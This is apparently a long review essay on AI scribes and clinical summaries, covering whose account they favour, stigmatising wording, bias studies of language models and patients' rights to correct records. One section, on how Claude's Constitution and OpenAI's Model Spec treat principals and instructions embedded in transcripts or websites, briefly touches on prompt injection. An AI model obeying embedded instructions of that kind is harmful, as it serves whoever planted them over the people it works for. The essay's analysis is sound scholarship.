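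The share of notes that mention the disagreement matters as well as the lean. In this invented example, it is just 35 of 200. A summariser that picked a side at random would have a lean of zero but would still hide most disagreements.

The disputed fact has to be one that both people could know, such as whether a phone call took place or what they agreed last time. The doctor is normally better placed to report a blood result, and the patient to say what the tablets felt like, so favoring that person's account could be justified. Both speakers should use plain language, because a patient who switched to technical terms would spoil the comparison. Researchers would also have to vary who speaks last and how confident each person sounds, and run every version several times. Clinicians should write notes from the same transcripts, since they may favor the professional's account more than the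 software does.

Testing whether summaries take the professional's viewpoint needs a different study design. Researchers could use consultations in which the clinician only asks questions and never voices an opinion. Any judgement of the patient in the draft summary, such as "limited insight" or "poor historian", would then have to come from the summariser.

### Learning from clinicians' notes

A professional slant may come from clinicians' own notes. Developers can train a summariser to reproduce these notes, or score its output by how closely it matches them. Both methods favour summaries that copy clinicians' selection and wording over those that keep sentences clinicians would have dropped. Billing also influences American notes, and even the clinician-written notes that researchers treat as a standard depart from their transcripts.

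Pastorino and Moosavi's work on news is the best evidence that reference texts matter. Their results suggest that plainly written examples can reduce framing, so examples full of "denies" and "non-compliant" could plausibly increase a clinical slant. But special training on clinical notes cannot be the whole explanation, because the small models in the cardiology study had none.

Hospitals can rarely check this themselves. According to Medical Economics, the Edinburgh review raises concerns about how little vendors disclose and about the documentation assumptions built into their models. A vendor could answer much of the question by training two versions of the same model, one on ordinary clinical notes and the other on notes that patients had read and corrected, and comparing their drafts.

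### Templates and their buyers

The evidence about templates is more direct. In Dumfries and Galloway, changing the template was enough to make the same tool leave out small talk. The Berlin template reserved space for the professional's categories but not for the patient's own explanation.

The organisation that buys an AI scribe usually chooses the template or accepts the vendor's, and the patient has no part in the purchase. Parker found that councils with tight budgets tend to run light-touch pilots and sometimes pare down procurement, which limits the evidence they gather. Some specialist providers promise to design a pilot and evaluation with every council that uses their tool. Joint pilots and evaluations are less likely when social workers use general-purpose tools unofficially.

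A template has more effect on how much space each viewpoint gets than on whether the summary records disagreements. A heading for "patient's explanation" would make room for "I'm worn out from looking after Mum", but the summariser could still write "low mood" later without noting that the patient disputed it.

### Quality scales and the Annals comparison

A scale for rating notes can also favour one perspective, depending on what it counts as quality. The Veterans Health Administration's comparison of AI scribes with clinicians, published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, used a rating scale. Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues recorded five simulated primary care visits and gave the audio to 11 AI scribes and 18 people, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical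 notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The people had not been in the room, so they had no advantage from seeing the patient.

Some of the recordings were difficult. NEJM Clinician reports that two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both the patient and the clinician wore masks. The study did not name the vendors.

Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. They used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which scores ten domains out of five, for a maximum of 50. Human notes scored higher in all five cases (HealthDay, 2026). The gap was widest for acute low back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 and AI notes 20.3. Across the cases, AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness (1.23 points), organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03). If no domain's gap exceeded 1.23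 points, the average total gap was at most about 12 points, so the back pain gap was far wider than the rest.

UW Medicine names five of the ten domains: accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness, organisation and comprehensiveness. None of them is about the patient's view. Usefulness comes closest, because it depends on the reader. "Non-compliant with medication" is useful to a colleague in a hurry, but it doesn't help a patient who wants the next doctor to know why the tablets were a problem.

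Reviewers can easily treat thoroughness as separate from the patient's view, as they did in the cardiology study. The Annals result is therefore strong evidence that these 11 scribes wrote worse notes than clinicians did, but it is of almost no use in determining whose perspective either group took.

Other evaluations rarely measure patient experience beyond simple satisfaction scores, according to Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record?*, and a patient can be satisfied with an appointment without ever seeing the note. One of the Edinburgh reviewers, quoted in SelectScience's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences, study finds*, calls patients' experiences "poorly considered".

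A scale can shape the notes only if vendors tune their products to it or hospitals use it to choose between products. It is therefore a plausible cause, but less well supported than templates. It is also a future risk, because a vendor that scored 20 out of 50 could raise its score a lot without keeping any more of the patient's explanation.

### Whom the model works for

Developers train general-purpose language models to follow their users' instructions. The user of an AI scribe is the clinician, or the vendor acting on the clinician's behalf, so a summariser might favour the clinician's account. Two leading developers publish documents on how their models should behave, and both documents discuss people other than the user.

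*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what Anthropic intends for its Claude models, distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts, from people whose interests it should only take into account. The principals are Anthropic, the companies that build products on Claude ("operators") and the users. If a vendor built a scribe on Claude, the vendor would be the operator, the clinician would normally be the user, and the patient would not be a principal.

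Their closest example is translation, where only the person who asked for the translation is a principal. Claude should still care about the wellbeing of the other party to the conversation. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side, but "without representing their interests in the negotiation".

In most medical appointments, the doctor and patient want much the same thing. An assessment that decides how much care a council will pay for is more like a negotiation. A summariser that was honest towards the client but did not represent the client's interests could record the assessment without any false statements and still do nothing to help the client's case.

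Under the constitution, Claude should also treat instructions inside a document as information, not as commands. If a patient says "please write down that I'm not depressed", the transcript then contains an instruction, which Claude should consider but doesn't have to follow. The same would apply if a doctor said "let's leave that out". But the doctor can also change the settings or edit the draft, which the patient generally can't do.

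Anthropic published that text in January 2026. In late November, the web version, *Claude's Constitution*, still described the document as the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude. It applies to mainline models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it.

OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. The new version groups its guidance under five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as including attention to "the circumstances of those affected". A clinical note affects the patient, but care also means following relevant professional norms, which in a clinic include writing "denies".

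Developers and users still direct the model within OpenAI's limits. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new Model Spec with the old one and finds the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI has cut back a passage on loving humanity, which it had classed as style guidance. The previous version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lists among the risks a third party who might mislead the model with malicious instructions hidden in a website.

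These documents are about whose instructions a model should follow, which is different from whose account it should accept. Neither company asks its models to accept the user's version of a disputed fact, and their honesty rules discourage it. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid sycophancy, meaning flattery or easy agreement that does not serve the user. If a clinician wanted an accurate note, a model that behaved as intended would record the disagreement.

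The more likely effect is on what counts as a good summary. The clinician wants something short, in clinical terms, that fits the template, and nobody instructing the model has asked for the sentence about the telly. Both documents also describe how models are meant to behave, and Anthropic concedes that Claude might not always behave that way.

Researchers could change the role-exchange test slightly by giving the summariser the same disputes but telling it that the patient had asked for the note, for their own records. If the summaries then favoured the patient, the likely cause would be the model's tendency to serve the user. If they still favoured the doctor, the notes the model was trained on would be a more likely cause.

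### Another clinician in the room

In a viewpoint in *The Lancet* that describes AI scribes as "narrative technologies", Kirsten Ostherr, Eivind Engebretsen and Angela Woods argue that a scribe functions more like "another clinician in the room" than a stenographer, because it exercises judgement, selects what to include and brings in assumptions. Durham University, where Woods works, adds that the accounts scribes produce stay in the patient's long-term record and influence later treatment.

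The comparison fits the running example, in which nobody said "low mood" but a second clinician listening from the corner might have thought it. This explains how a note can take a professional's viewpoint without deferring to the professional who was there. It also suggests that a psychiatrist may need to correct the draft for their own sake as well as the patient's.

The comparison is less apt in other ways, because a second clinician would have duties to the patient, could explain an opinion when asked, and might tell a colleague afterwards that the patient had a point. A scribe has no such duties, and usually neither the patient nor the clinician can see its reasons. If anything, this strengthens the case for caution, since a scribe can introduce another clinician's assumptions without being accountable for them as a clinician would be. The article is an argument by scholars in the medical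 humanities, and it does not measure how often scribes import assumptions or which ones.

Its five priorities are to improve people's understanding of AI, make the technology more transparent and representative, put patients' perspectives at the centre of design and evaluation, make consent meaningful, and study how AI affects patients' and clinicians' understanding of illness over the long term. The second priority includes developing the tools to improve health outcomes rather than efficiency or revenue, which would change vendors' goals as well as the content of the notes.

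### When the recording outranks both speakers

A small trial in South Korea complicates the idea that the professional benefits. For *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues built an AI scribe called Care Fish, which four social workers who visited older people at home used for two weeks. Care Fish was a technology probe, a working prototype that researchers put into real use to learn how people respond to it.

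The workers found the tool helpful. It picked up information they had missed during interviews, and they corrected its mistakes when they re-entered the text into their existing systems. Scribes are usually meant to remove that tedious extra step, but here it made the workers read the draft.

Workers also began to treat the recording and the AI-generated citations as a kind of authority and to compare their own observations against them. Joung and colleagues conclude that this reinforced an existing hierarchy that ranks institutional ways of knowing above what workers see and what clients say. Clients and workers also spoke differently because they expected the scribe to record them.

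A recording could lower the standing of a client's speech even though it preserves what the client said. This may be because a cited extract looks like evidence, while the rest of what the client said, and whatever the worker noticed about the state of the kitchen, starts to look like mere impression. If so, the summary gives more weight to whatever the system can capture, which disadvantages both the client and the worker.

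A study of four workers over two weeks cannot show that this happens generally, and the researchers designed the tool they were studying. Korean home care also differs from a British or American psychiatric clinic. The finding is still a reason to include the worker's own observations in any test of deference. Joung and colleagues suggest designs that make the scribe's perspective visible to its users.

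### Whose document the note is

A serious objection to much of this is that a clinical note is the clinician's document and ought to reflect the clinician's perspective. The clinician signs it and answers for it. Colleagues read it to learn what a trained person made of the situation, and a note that only repeated what the patient thought would serve them badly. UW Medicine also treats the clinician as the author when it advises that scribes should produce drafts and not replace "clinician-authored notes".

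The reply is right about the assessment and plan. If the psychiatrist thinks the patient is depressed, the note should include that opinion even if the patient rejects it. The reply also justifies giving the patient's account somewhat less space, because a colleague may need only an outline of ten minutes of history.

The clinician's authorship of the note does much less to justify settling disagreements with the patient without recording them. A journalist is the author of an interview but cannot change the answers, and the history in a clinical note also consists mainly of someone else's statements. The clinician's colleagues need to know about a disagreement too. A doctor who reads "low mood" without knowing that the patient disputes it may prescribe another antidepressant to someone who is likely to stop taking it.

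The reply also defends the perspective of a particular clinician who met the patient and formed a view. An AI scribe can supply a view that only resembles what clinicians usually write. If the psychiatrist signs the note in a hurry, it presents as a professional's a view that no clinician held, and the clinician's authorship cannot justify it.

The reply is weaker in social work. Joung and colleagues point out that social work records mediate between clients and the welfare system, determining eligibility and affecting whose needs officials recognise. A psychiatrist's private reasoning belongs in a psychiatric note, but a record used to decide whether someone gets help with washing and dressing has to contain that person's own account of what they cannot do, no matter who signs it.

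## What happens once the summary is in the record

By one estimate, clinicians type only 18% of American inpatient progress notes by hand and import or copy most of the rest. A phrase like "non-compliant with medication" in a signed note could therefore reappear for years in notes by people who never asked why the patient stopped taking it. Insurers and lawyers may also read these notes, and Deconstructing Stigma's *Stigma Doesn’t Stop at the Clinic Door* mentions their use in custody disputes and disability claims.

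### Effects on the next clinician

To test whether wording matters, researchers write two versions of a fictional case and randomly assign each reader to one. In an experiment published in 2018, 413 medical students and junior doctors at an American teaching hospital read about a man in the emergency department with severe pain from sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. In one version he "still has 10/10 pain", while in the other he was "insisting" that it was "still a 10" and had earlier been hanging out with friends outside McDonald's. The researchers assembled the second, stigmatising version from real hospital records and kept the medical information the same in both.

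Readers of the stigmatising note thought less of the patient, averaging 20.3 on an attitude scale from 7 to 35, against 25.1 for readers of the other note. The junior doctors also chose less intensive pain relief for him after reading the stigmatising note (4.7 against 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7). Many readers could point out the loaded phrases when asked afterwards, but 45% of those who read the stigmatising note thought its author's attitude to the patient was neutral or positive. The two notes differed in about 20 places, so a single phrase in a real record probably has a smaller effect.

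*Transmission of Bias in the Medical Record* (2023) found a similar drop in attitudes (4.8 points) among 75 American trainees in rehabilitation medicine who read about a patient with a spinal cord injury. The effect on treatment looks smaller. In *Effects of Stigmatizing Language on Trainees’ Clinical Decision-Making in Substance Use Disorders* (2025), Sheth, Wilson and colleagues gave 366 medical students one of two versions of a case of opioid withdrawal. Students who read the stigmatising version chose less effective treatment, but the wording explained only 1.3% of the variation in their choices. Students who had more teaching on addiction chose better treatment.

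The evidence is weaker for psychiatric cases. When 87 students at an American osteopathic medical school rated a patient with depression and another with schizophrenia, stigmatising wording made no significant difference to either rating. A study would need about 600 people to reliably detect an effect as small as the one Sheth and colleagues found, so this result doesn't rule out such an effect. The rating also combined possible signs of prejudice, such as distrust of the patient's history, with ordinary clinical judgements, such as how severe the illness was.

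A stigmatised diagnosis does not always bias clinicians against a patient. Hastings and Hahn (2026), in *A borderline personality disorder diagnosis may improve clinical psychology trainees' treatment beliefs*, showed 242 British trainees the same referral letter with or without the diagnosis. Those who saw the diagnosis were more optimistic about treating the patient and about working with her. Hastings and Hahn had expected the opposite, partly because of an earlier experiment by Lam and colleagues. In that experiment, 265 professionals watched a video of someone with panic disorder, and those who had been told about a borderline diagnosis were more pessimistic.

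Hastings and Hahn suggest that the label may now carry less stigma among trainees. Another possible reason is that the diagnosis in the referral letter explained the symptoms and pointed to known treatments, whereas in the video it was an extra fact about someone with a different problem. If so, a label does most harm when it has little to do with why the patient came, as happened with Elyn Saks's headache.

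The effects of wording are harder to identify in real records. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (2025) used a language model to measure the share of negative sentences in psychiatric notes on 29,005 patients. Patients whose notes had a higher share had higher odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis, and the odds were highest for Black men whose notes had many negative sentences. These sentences may have influenced the diagnosis, but clinicians may also write more of them about patients who are already psychotic.

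Singh (2026), in *Deadly Stigma*, comes closer to showing a cause by comparing hospital patients just above and just below the cutoff for obesity. The two groups did not differ in health, but patients just above the cutoff received less diagnostic effort and more of them died in hospital. The most stigmatising clinicians wrote more judgmental notes about these patients and accounted for the extra deaths. This is strong evidence about prejudice but weaker evidence about wording, because the notes may only have reflected attitudes that were already affecting care.

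### Effects on language models

Software also increasingly reads notes, to summarise a patient's history or suggest what to do next. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the sickle cell experiment at Johns Hopkins University with language models as the readers, and added cases of obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (a condition of widespread pain). They tested nine models released in 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

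For each condition, the team wrote a neutral note and 21 stigmatising substitutions, seven each for doubt, blame and what they call maligning.

| Type | Neutral | Stigmatising |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" | "poor effort with range of motion testing" |
| Blame | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" |
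| Maligning | "he believes he may have fibromyalgia" | "based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" |

The researchers made 15 versions of each note with different numbers and types of substitution, and 128 variants of each version with different names, ages, genders and races (or, for sickle cell disease, sexual orientations). Each model therefore answered 1,920 queries per condition. For each query, it chose one of four treatment plans, scored 0 for the least responsive, 50 for either of the two intermediate plans and 100 for the most comprehensive. For sickle cell pain, the options ranged from ketorolac, which is not an opioid, to a large dose of the opioid hydromorphone. The models also completed the attitude scale.

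All nine models chose less intensive care when the notes were stigmatising. A single stigmatising sentence significantly shifted both treatment and attitudes, and further sentences shifted them more. Huang and colleagues show the sizes of these effects in charts and rank them in the text without giving figures. Doubt reduced treatment scores most, while blame worsened attitudes most. Treatment scores fell furthest for fibromyalgia, which no blood test or scan can confirm. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed their treatment choices most and GLM-5.0 least. Wording had a far larger effect than the patient's demographic details, so a hospital that tested a model only by changing names and genders could miss the larger effect.

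The attitude scores are less informative than they seem because one item asks how likely the patient is to "fail to comply with medical advice", and a model that has just read "noncompliant" can answer "likely" without prejudice. The treatment scores also go up when more is done for the patient, although a higher opioid dose or an extra scan is not always better care. The 128 variants are near-copies of one story, so the statistical tests show only that the effect is consistent within four stories, and it may not hold for patients in general.

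The paper stresses that vital signs and test results were identical in each pair, but some of the substitutions removed information as well as changing the tone. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient uses a manual wheelchair and has moved to a flat three blocks uphill from the bus stop, so he could not get his last refill of hydroxyurea, a drug that helps prevent pain crises. The stigmatising note still mentions the move and the wheelchair, but it calls him "poorly compliant with hydroxyurea" without connecting this to his circumstances. A model might reasonably suggest different plans for a patient who cannot reach the pharmacy and one who won't take the drug. The study is therefore a poorer test of tone alone but a better guide to clinical notes, where blame often replaces the patient's reason. The draft in the running example did this when it replaced the patient's reason for stopping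 the tablets with "non-compliant".

It may also explain why one remedy worked less well than another. Huang and colleagues took the most affected model for each condition and either let it reason at length before answering or had it first rewrite the note in neutral language. Longer reasoning reduced the bias but did not remove it. Rewriting was less effective, which the team attributes to models' difficulty in recognising stigmatising language. But the instructions also forbade adding anything that was not in the note, so a model could soften "poorly compliant" but could not restore the link to the bus stop. The main experiment turned reasoning off or as low as each model allowed, so products that use more of it may be less affected.

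Other researchers have had more success at detecting such language. *Detecting Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Notes with Large Language Models* (Sethi, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained specifically for the task, which reached 97.9% accuracy on intensive care notes from outside its training data. High accuracy can be misleading when the target is rare. Explicit doubt appeared in under 1% of the notes in Beach's large study, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right about more than 99% of them. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026) adds that results vary with the model's size and settings, the prompt and the type of note. Even after the language is detected, someone still has to find out what the patient's reason was, which is harder.

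None of the four conditions was psychiatric, and Huang and colleagues list psychiatric disorders among those that still need testing. Fibromyalgia is the nearest comparison, because its diagnosis depends heavily on what the patient reports. If it was the most affected because it lacks objective tests, psychiatric notes could be at least as vulnerable.

### Records as training data

A note can also influence future models if developers train them on old records. In *Scaling injustice*, the psychiatrist Akinlade (2026) makes this argument about dissociative identity disorder, in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and recurrent gaps in memory. Many clinicians doubt the diagnosis, and patients wait an average of 6 to 12 years for it.

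Akinlade imagines a patient on their sixth diagnosis in eight years. Each new clinician has read "non-adherent" and "presents inconsistently" in the earlier notes, and none has recorded the childhood trauma or the dissociative episodes. Electronic records make this worse because they have fixed fields for identity and little room for narrative. The patient's account gets scattered across entries and starts to look incoherent. Those records, with names removed, then help train a system that predicts which patients are high-risk. Akinlade concludes that such a system will repeat the original disbelief faster and more widely, and that patients will find it harder to contest.

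Akinlade's brief account of the mechanism understates the worry, because developers may test a system against the same kind of records they trained it on. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 patients have the disorder and clinicians have diagnosed five. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would miss the other 15 and still score 100%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of stigmatising language on a model that predicts which patients will die. Developers can at least check that model's predictions against deaths, which hospitals record whatever the doctor thought of the patient, but they have no comparable record of missed psychiatric diagnoses.

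Akinlade's article argues a position and does not test a trained model. Developers can also correct for known gaps in their data. Akinlade asks them to state publicly how the records came about and whose views they exclude, to audit how well the records represent diagnoses like this one, and to give patients a say in how their data are used.

Akinlade also suggests better wording for notes, with mixed results. One example changes "claims to have no memory of the events" to "reports amnesia to the event", which removes the doubt. In another, a woman says she has no control over her binge eating and finds herself surrounded by snack wrappers. The suggested version has her reporting "fragmented memories and amnesia", though she reports neither in the original. A clinician could reasonably ask her about memory gaps, but recording them as her report before she has confirmed them replaces her account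 with a more sympathetic theory.

### When patients read about themselves

People can change in response to how others classify them, and the classification may then change to fit them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect. Gauld, Nicolle and colleagues (2025), in *The role of clinicians in the looping effect*, retell his best-known example, multiple personality disorder, now called dissociative identity disorder. In the 1970s, books and films made a few striking cases famous. Patients at first typically had two or three personalities, but as the diagnosis became better known, some presented with up to a hundred, and psychiatrists revised their description of the disorder to match. Many psychiatrists also came to believe that childhood abuse was the main cause and looked for memories of it, and patients then began to report abuse.

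Akinlade describes patients with this disorder whom clinicians disbelieve, while Hacking's history describes clinicians whose expectations helped shape what patients told them. The two accounts are in tension, but both can be true, of different patients or even of the same one. Hacking's account does not show that any particular memory was false, but it gives another reason to keep a clinician's theory separate from the patient's report.

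Gauld and colleagues divide the loop into a forward part, in which the diagnosis changes how patients understand and describe themselves, and a feedback part, in which clinicians learn from those changes. They give the example of autistic women whose difficulties an inexperienced clinician may overlook. After a diagnosis, the women can often explain their difficulties better, and the clinician becomes better at recognising autism in other women. Gauld and colleagues think such loops can improve psychiatry. They use the term "looping break" for what happens when prejudice or a lack of shared concepts stops clinicians from taking in what patients say.

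AI scribes could affect both parts of the loop, although Gauld and colleagues do not discuss them. The patient in the running example might read "low mood" in the note and start using the phrase, including at the next appointment. The scribe would then accurately record it as the patient's own words, and a later reader would see two notes that agreed. A scribe that turned every unusual description into a standard term would also keep clinicians from seeing the descriptions that might lead them to revise the term. No study has followed patients through this sequence.

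Reading a note can also upset patients. Doximity's *When AI Writes the Medical Record, Who Controls the Stigma?*, an essay by a palliative care physician, mentions that over one in ten patients felt disrespected or mislabelled. But patients who read their notes can also find mistakes, as Healthwatch England found with drug names and diagnoses, and Akinlade expects access to build trust as well as correct errors. A patient may be upset to read "non-compliant" but is also best placed to supply the missing reason.

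### Asking for a correction

The Cures Act lets American patients read their notes, but their right to ask for a change comes from HIPAA, the country's main health privacy law. A provider can refuse if it considers the entry accurate and complete. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, and the provider may write a rebuttal. Whenever the provider later discloses the disputed entry, it has to include the statement or an accurate summary of it, so recipients may not see the patient's own words.

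HIPAA has no separate test for professional opinion. A psychiatrist can maintain that "limited insight" accurately records a clinical judgement, and the patient's main remedy is then a statement of disagreement. The right of access also has an exception for psychotherapy notes, but it covers only notes that a therapist keeps separate from the rest of the record, not ordinary psychiatric notes.

The General Data Protection Regulation applies in the European Union, and Britain kept its own version. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement. Opinions about a person count as personal data, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in the 2017 Nowak case, which concerned an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script. The court also held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the record. A candidate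 cannot use Article 16 to change wrong answers, because the script accurately shows what the candidate knew.

British regulators similarly accept in their guidance that a clinical opinion is subjective and hard to call inaccurate, as long as the record makes clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. A diagnosis that turns out to be wrong usually stays in the record beside the later finding, because it shows what the doctor thought at the time and explains the treatment.

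The patient in the running example would have the best chance with a factual request, such as asking the clinic to add that they stopped the tablets in March because of how the tablets made them feel, and that they had told the last doctor. The clinic could add this without anyone having to withdraw a judgement. If "low mood" appears in the history, the patient could object that they never reported it. "Limited insight" is harder to remove. But if the draft does not show whether the psychiatrist or the software made that judgement, it fits poorly with guidance that a record should show whose opinion it contains.

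In practice the patient also needs evidence of what they said, and the clinic may have deleted the recording as soon as the psychiatrist checked the note. Both legal systems expect an organisation that accepts a correction to tell at least some of those who received copies of the original, but a model already trained on the old text is not easily corrected.

### How carers judge AI note-taking

In the experiment that Jed Meers described to the webinar on social care, carers objected to AI summaries that nobody had checked. The experiment also compared AI with ordinary note-taking. Meers and colleagues analysed answers from 1,102 carers, about half of whom looked after someone who had been through a needs assessment. The paper's title suggests a sample of the general public, but all the respondents were carers. They read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during a social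 worker's visit. In one version, the social worker types notes and reviews them afterwards. In another, AI summarises a recording and the social worker corrects the summary. In the third, the social worker uses the AI summary without checking it.

The carers then rated nine aspects of fairness. The table gives net agreement (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) for five of them.

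| The process… | Typed notes | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| treated Alex as a person | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

Average ratings for typed notes and checked AI summaries did not differ significantly on six of the nine aspects, according to the paper's table (five in its text). Checking did not remove concerns about privacy or about whether Alex was treated as a person. Carers had doubts about control even when the social worker typed the notes, and an unchecked summary made those doubts much worse.

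The experiment had no version in which the social worker typed notes and never reviewed them, so some of the hostility to unchecked AI may have been a reaction to a professional skipping an obvious step. The carers were also judging a story, and they never saw a summary with a mistake in it.

In written comments, some carers who broadly welcomed the technology wanted the person being assessed to receive the summary, correct it and be able to challenge it. One critic asked what would happen if a patient changed their mind partway through, and whether the AI would "just take the first answer".

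## When a distorted summary is an injustice

The carers in that experiment thought an unchecked AI summary was unfair to Alex. Epistemic injustice is a narrower charge than unfairness, and there is a good argument that no summariser can commit the testimonial kind. Fricker's definition requires "identity prejudice in the hearer", and a summariser is not a hearer in that sense. It turned "I'm not depressed" into "low mood" without judging whether the patient was honest.

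### No one to disbelieve the patient

Nielsen and colleagues apply this requirement strictly. They point out that the consultant in Munich who mistook a young man's true claim about the Soviet leader for a delusion may simply have been wrong. If a human misjudgement counts as an injustice only once someone has shown prejudice, a software error seems unable to count at all. Fricker herself wants the concept to stay "bounded and specific" so that it doesn't cover every unfair exchange.

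Ursin and Salloch call AI scribes epistemic agents because the software selects and phrases what becomes knowledge about the patient, but they accept that it lacks intentionality (roughly, beliefs and purposes of its own). Comparing scribes with current practice, they list testimonial injustice as a risk with clinicians, and "epistemic failures", such as attributing words to the wrong speaker, as a risk with scribes. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (2025), a review of research on chatbots, adds that software lacks human experts' duties, such as to be truthful and to justify their beliefs.

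The objection holds for the summariser, but it is narrower than it seems. Hermeneutical injustice is a gap in shared concepts, so it doesn't require a culprit. The patient also has human hearers. The clinician who signs the note listened to the patient, and colleagues who read it later decide how far to believe what the patient tells them. The difficulty is explaining how prejudice could work through a text that no prejudiced person wrote.

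### Blaming the whole arrangement

One explanation, from Pozzi (2023) in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, is that the injustice lies in the combination of tool, clinician and institution. The paper's example is a different kind of software. American states keep databases of opioid prescriptions to limit addiction, and an algorithm called NarxCare scores each patient's risk of misusing the drugs. In July 2020 a hospital discharged a woman called Kathryn while she was still unwell, with a remark about how high some of the risk scores in her chart were. She knew that she had never misused opioids, but the score counted for more than her word.

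Pozzi starts from the fact that doctors can confirm a broken bone with an X-ray but have to take chronic pain largely on trust. They therefore look for signs that a speaker is worth believing, which Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was one. Pozzi thinks the risk score has become another, and a poor one. In a companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), she explains that travelling a long way to a pharmacy and seeing several doctors both raise the score. People who live in the countryside or are seriously ill often have to do both. The score may also include criminal history, which counts against groups that the police watch more closely.

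Doctors can lose their licence for overprescribing, so ignoring a high score is risky for them. Nobody in this chain has to think badly of Kathryn. Pozzi borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea that exclusion becomes structural when institutions shut people out "without anyone having to decide to do so". A colleague may notice one doctor's bias and correct it, but that safeguard disappears when every doctor sees the same score and none can inspect how the company calculated it.

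The weak point in Pozzi's argument is that it loosens Fricker's condition. Fricker requires prejudice about who the speaker is, while Pozzi requires only that the reasons for disregarding a patient are "epistemically invalid", with prejudice as an example. Trusting a bad score too much is an invalid reason to disregard a patient, but it is not prejudice against anyone. Pozzi's argument is strongest where an input to the score is a proxy for race or poverty, as criminal history may be.

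Much of this applies to clinical notes. "Poor historian" and "limited insight" explicitly mark how trustworthy a patient is, and labels like these follow Akinlade's imagined patient from one clinician to the next. The scale is also comparable. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) reports that one large practice group generated more than 2.5 million notes within a year of introducing AI scribes. One product's habitual wording can therefore reach far more patients than any doctor's could.

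A note is easier to challenge than a score because the clinician can read and change it. De Proost and Pozzi (2024) argue in *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* that an institution's opacity can itself lead to new forms of testimonial injustice. A clinic would come close to this if it deleted its recordings and could not explain how its AI scribe selected what to include, because a patient who objected to the note would have no recording or explanation to support the objection. Even then, the charge of injustice is persuasive only if someone can identify the decision that made the arrangement unfair and the reason for it.

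### Extending the concept to generative AI

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends the concept by proposing four kinds of injustice. None of its examples involve clinical notes, so the last column below suggests the nearest equivalents in clinical notes.

| Kind | Their example | Nearest equivalent in a note |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified testimonial injustice | GPT-3.5 repeated the claim that parents bereaved by a school shooting were paid actors | A draft repeats the doubtful wording of older notes |
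| Manipulative testimonial injustice | Users of the forum 4chan made racist images with Microsoft's image generator | A professional tells the tool to make a complainant sound unreliable |
| Hermeneutical ignorance | Midjourney gave people from many cultures and periods the same broad American smile | Many descriptions of despair all become "low mood" |
| Hermeneutical access injustice | GPT-3.5 gave different casualty figures for the same airstrike in different languages | Transcription fails more often for some speakers |

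They address the missing hearer by reversing the definition. In the algorithmic case, people give the software too much credibility and believe its version over the person's, whereas in the human case a listener gives the speaker too little. A colleague who trusts a signed note over the patient who disputes it would fit this description.

The comparison fits amplification least well. In the test that Kay and colleagues cite, the company NewsGuard asked GPT-3.5 to write up 100 known false narratives, and it did so for 80. Kay and colleagues accept that this was a simulation, not an authentic injustice. The testers asked for falsehoods, whereas nobody asks a scribe to discredit the patient, and the first person to read a scribe's summary has just heard the conversation.

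Hermeneutical ignorance is a closer match. Kay and colleagues trace it to what the models lack, such as bodily experience and a cultural history. These limits could distort anybody's words, so they would be an injustice only if they distorted some people's words more than others', perhaps because the training text contained little written by people like them.

*Cautious optimism* (2025), a study of public views on medical AI, uses a definition of epistemic injustice that includes "systematic distortion or misrepresentation of your meanings". Much of the reframing researchers have measured might meet that definition, whether or not it was related to who the person was. Nielsen and colleagues warn against broadening concepts in this way. If the term covers every systematic fault in a summary, a hospital can no longer use it to identify which faults involve discrimination.

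### When data contradict a psychiatric patient

Digital phenotyping means inferring a person's mental state from data that a phone or watch collects, such as movement, calls and sleep. Slack and Barclay (2023), in *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, ask what happens when the data suggest depression and the person denies it. They expect many clinicians to trust the data over the person. A psychiatric history already lowers the person's credibility, and psychiatry has so few objective measures that sensor data may look more reliable than they are. The clinician may then treat the denial as a symptom. In one case Slack and Barclay retell, staff detained a man called Andrew, who had a history of psychosis, because he was "excessively polite" and had worn a suit to his grandmother's funeral, which the staff took for a sign of grandiosity.

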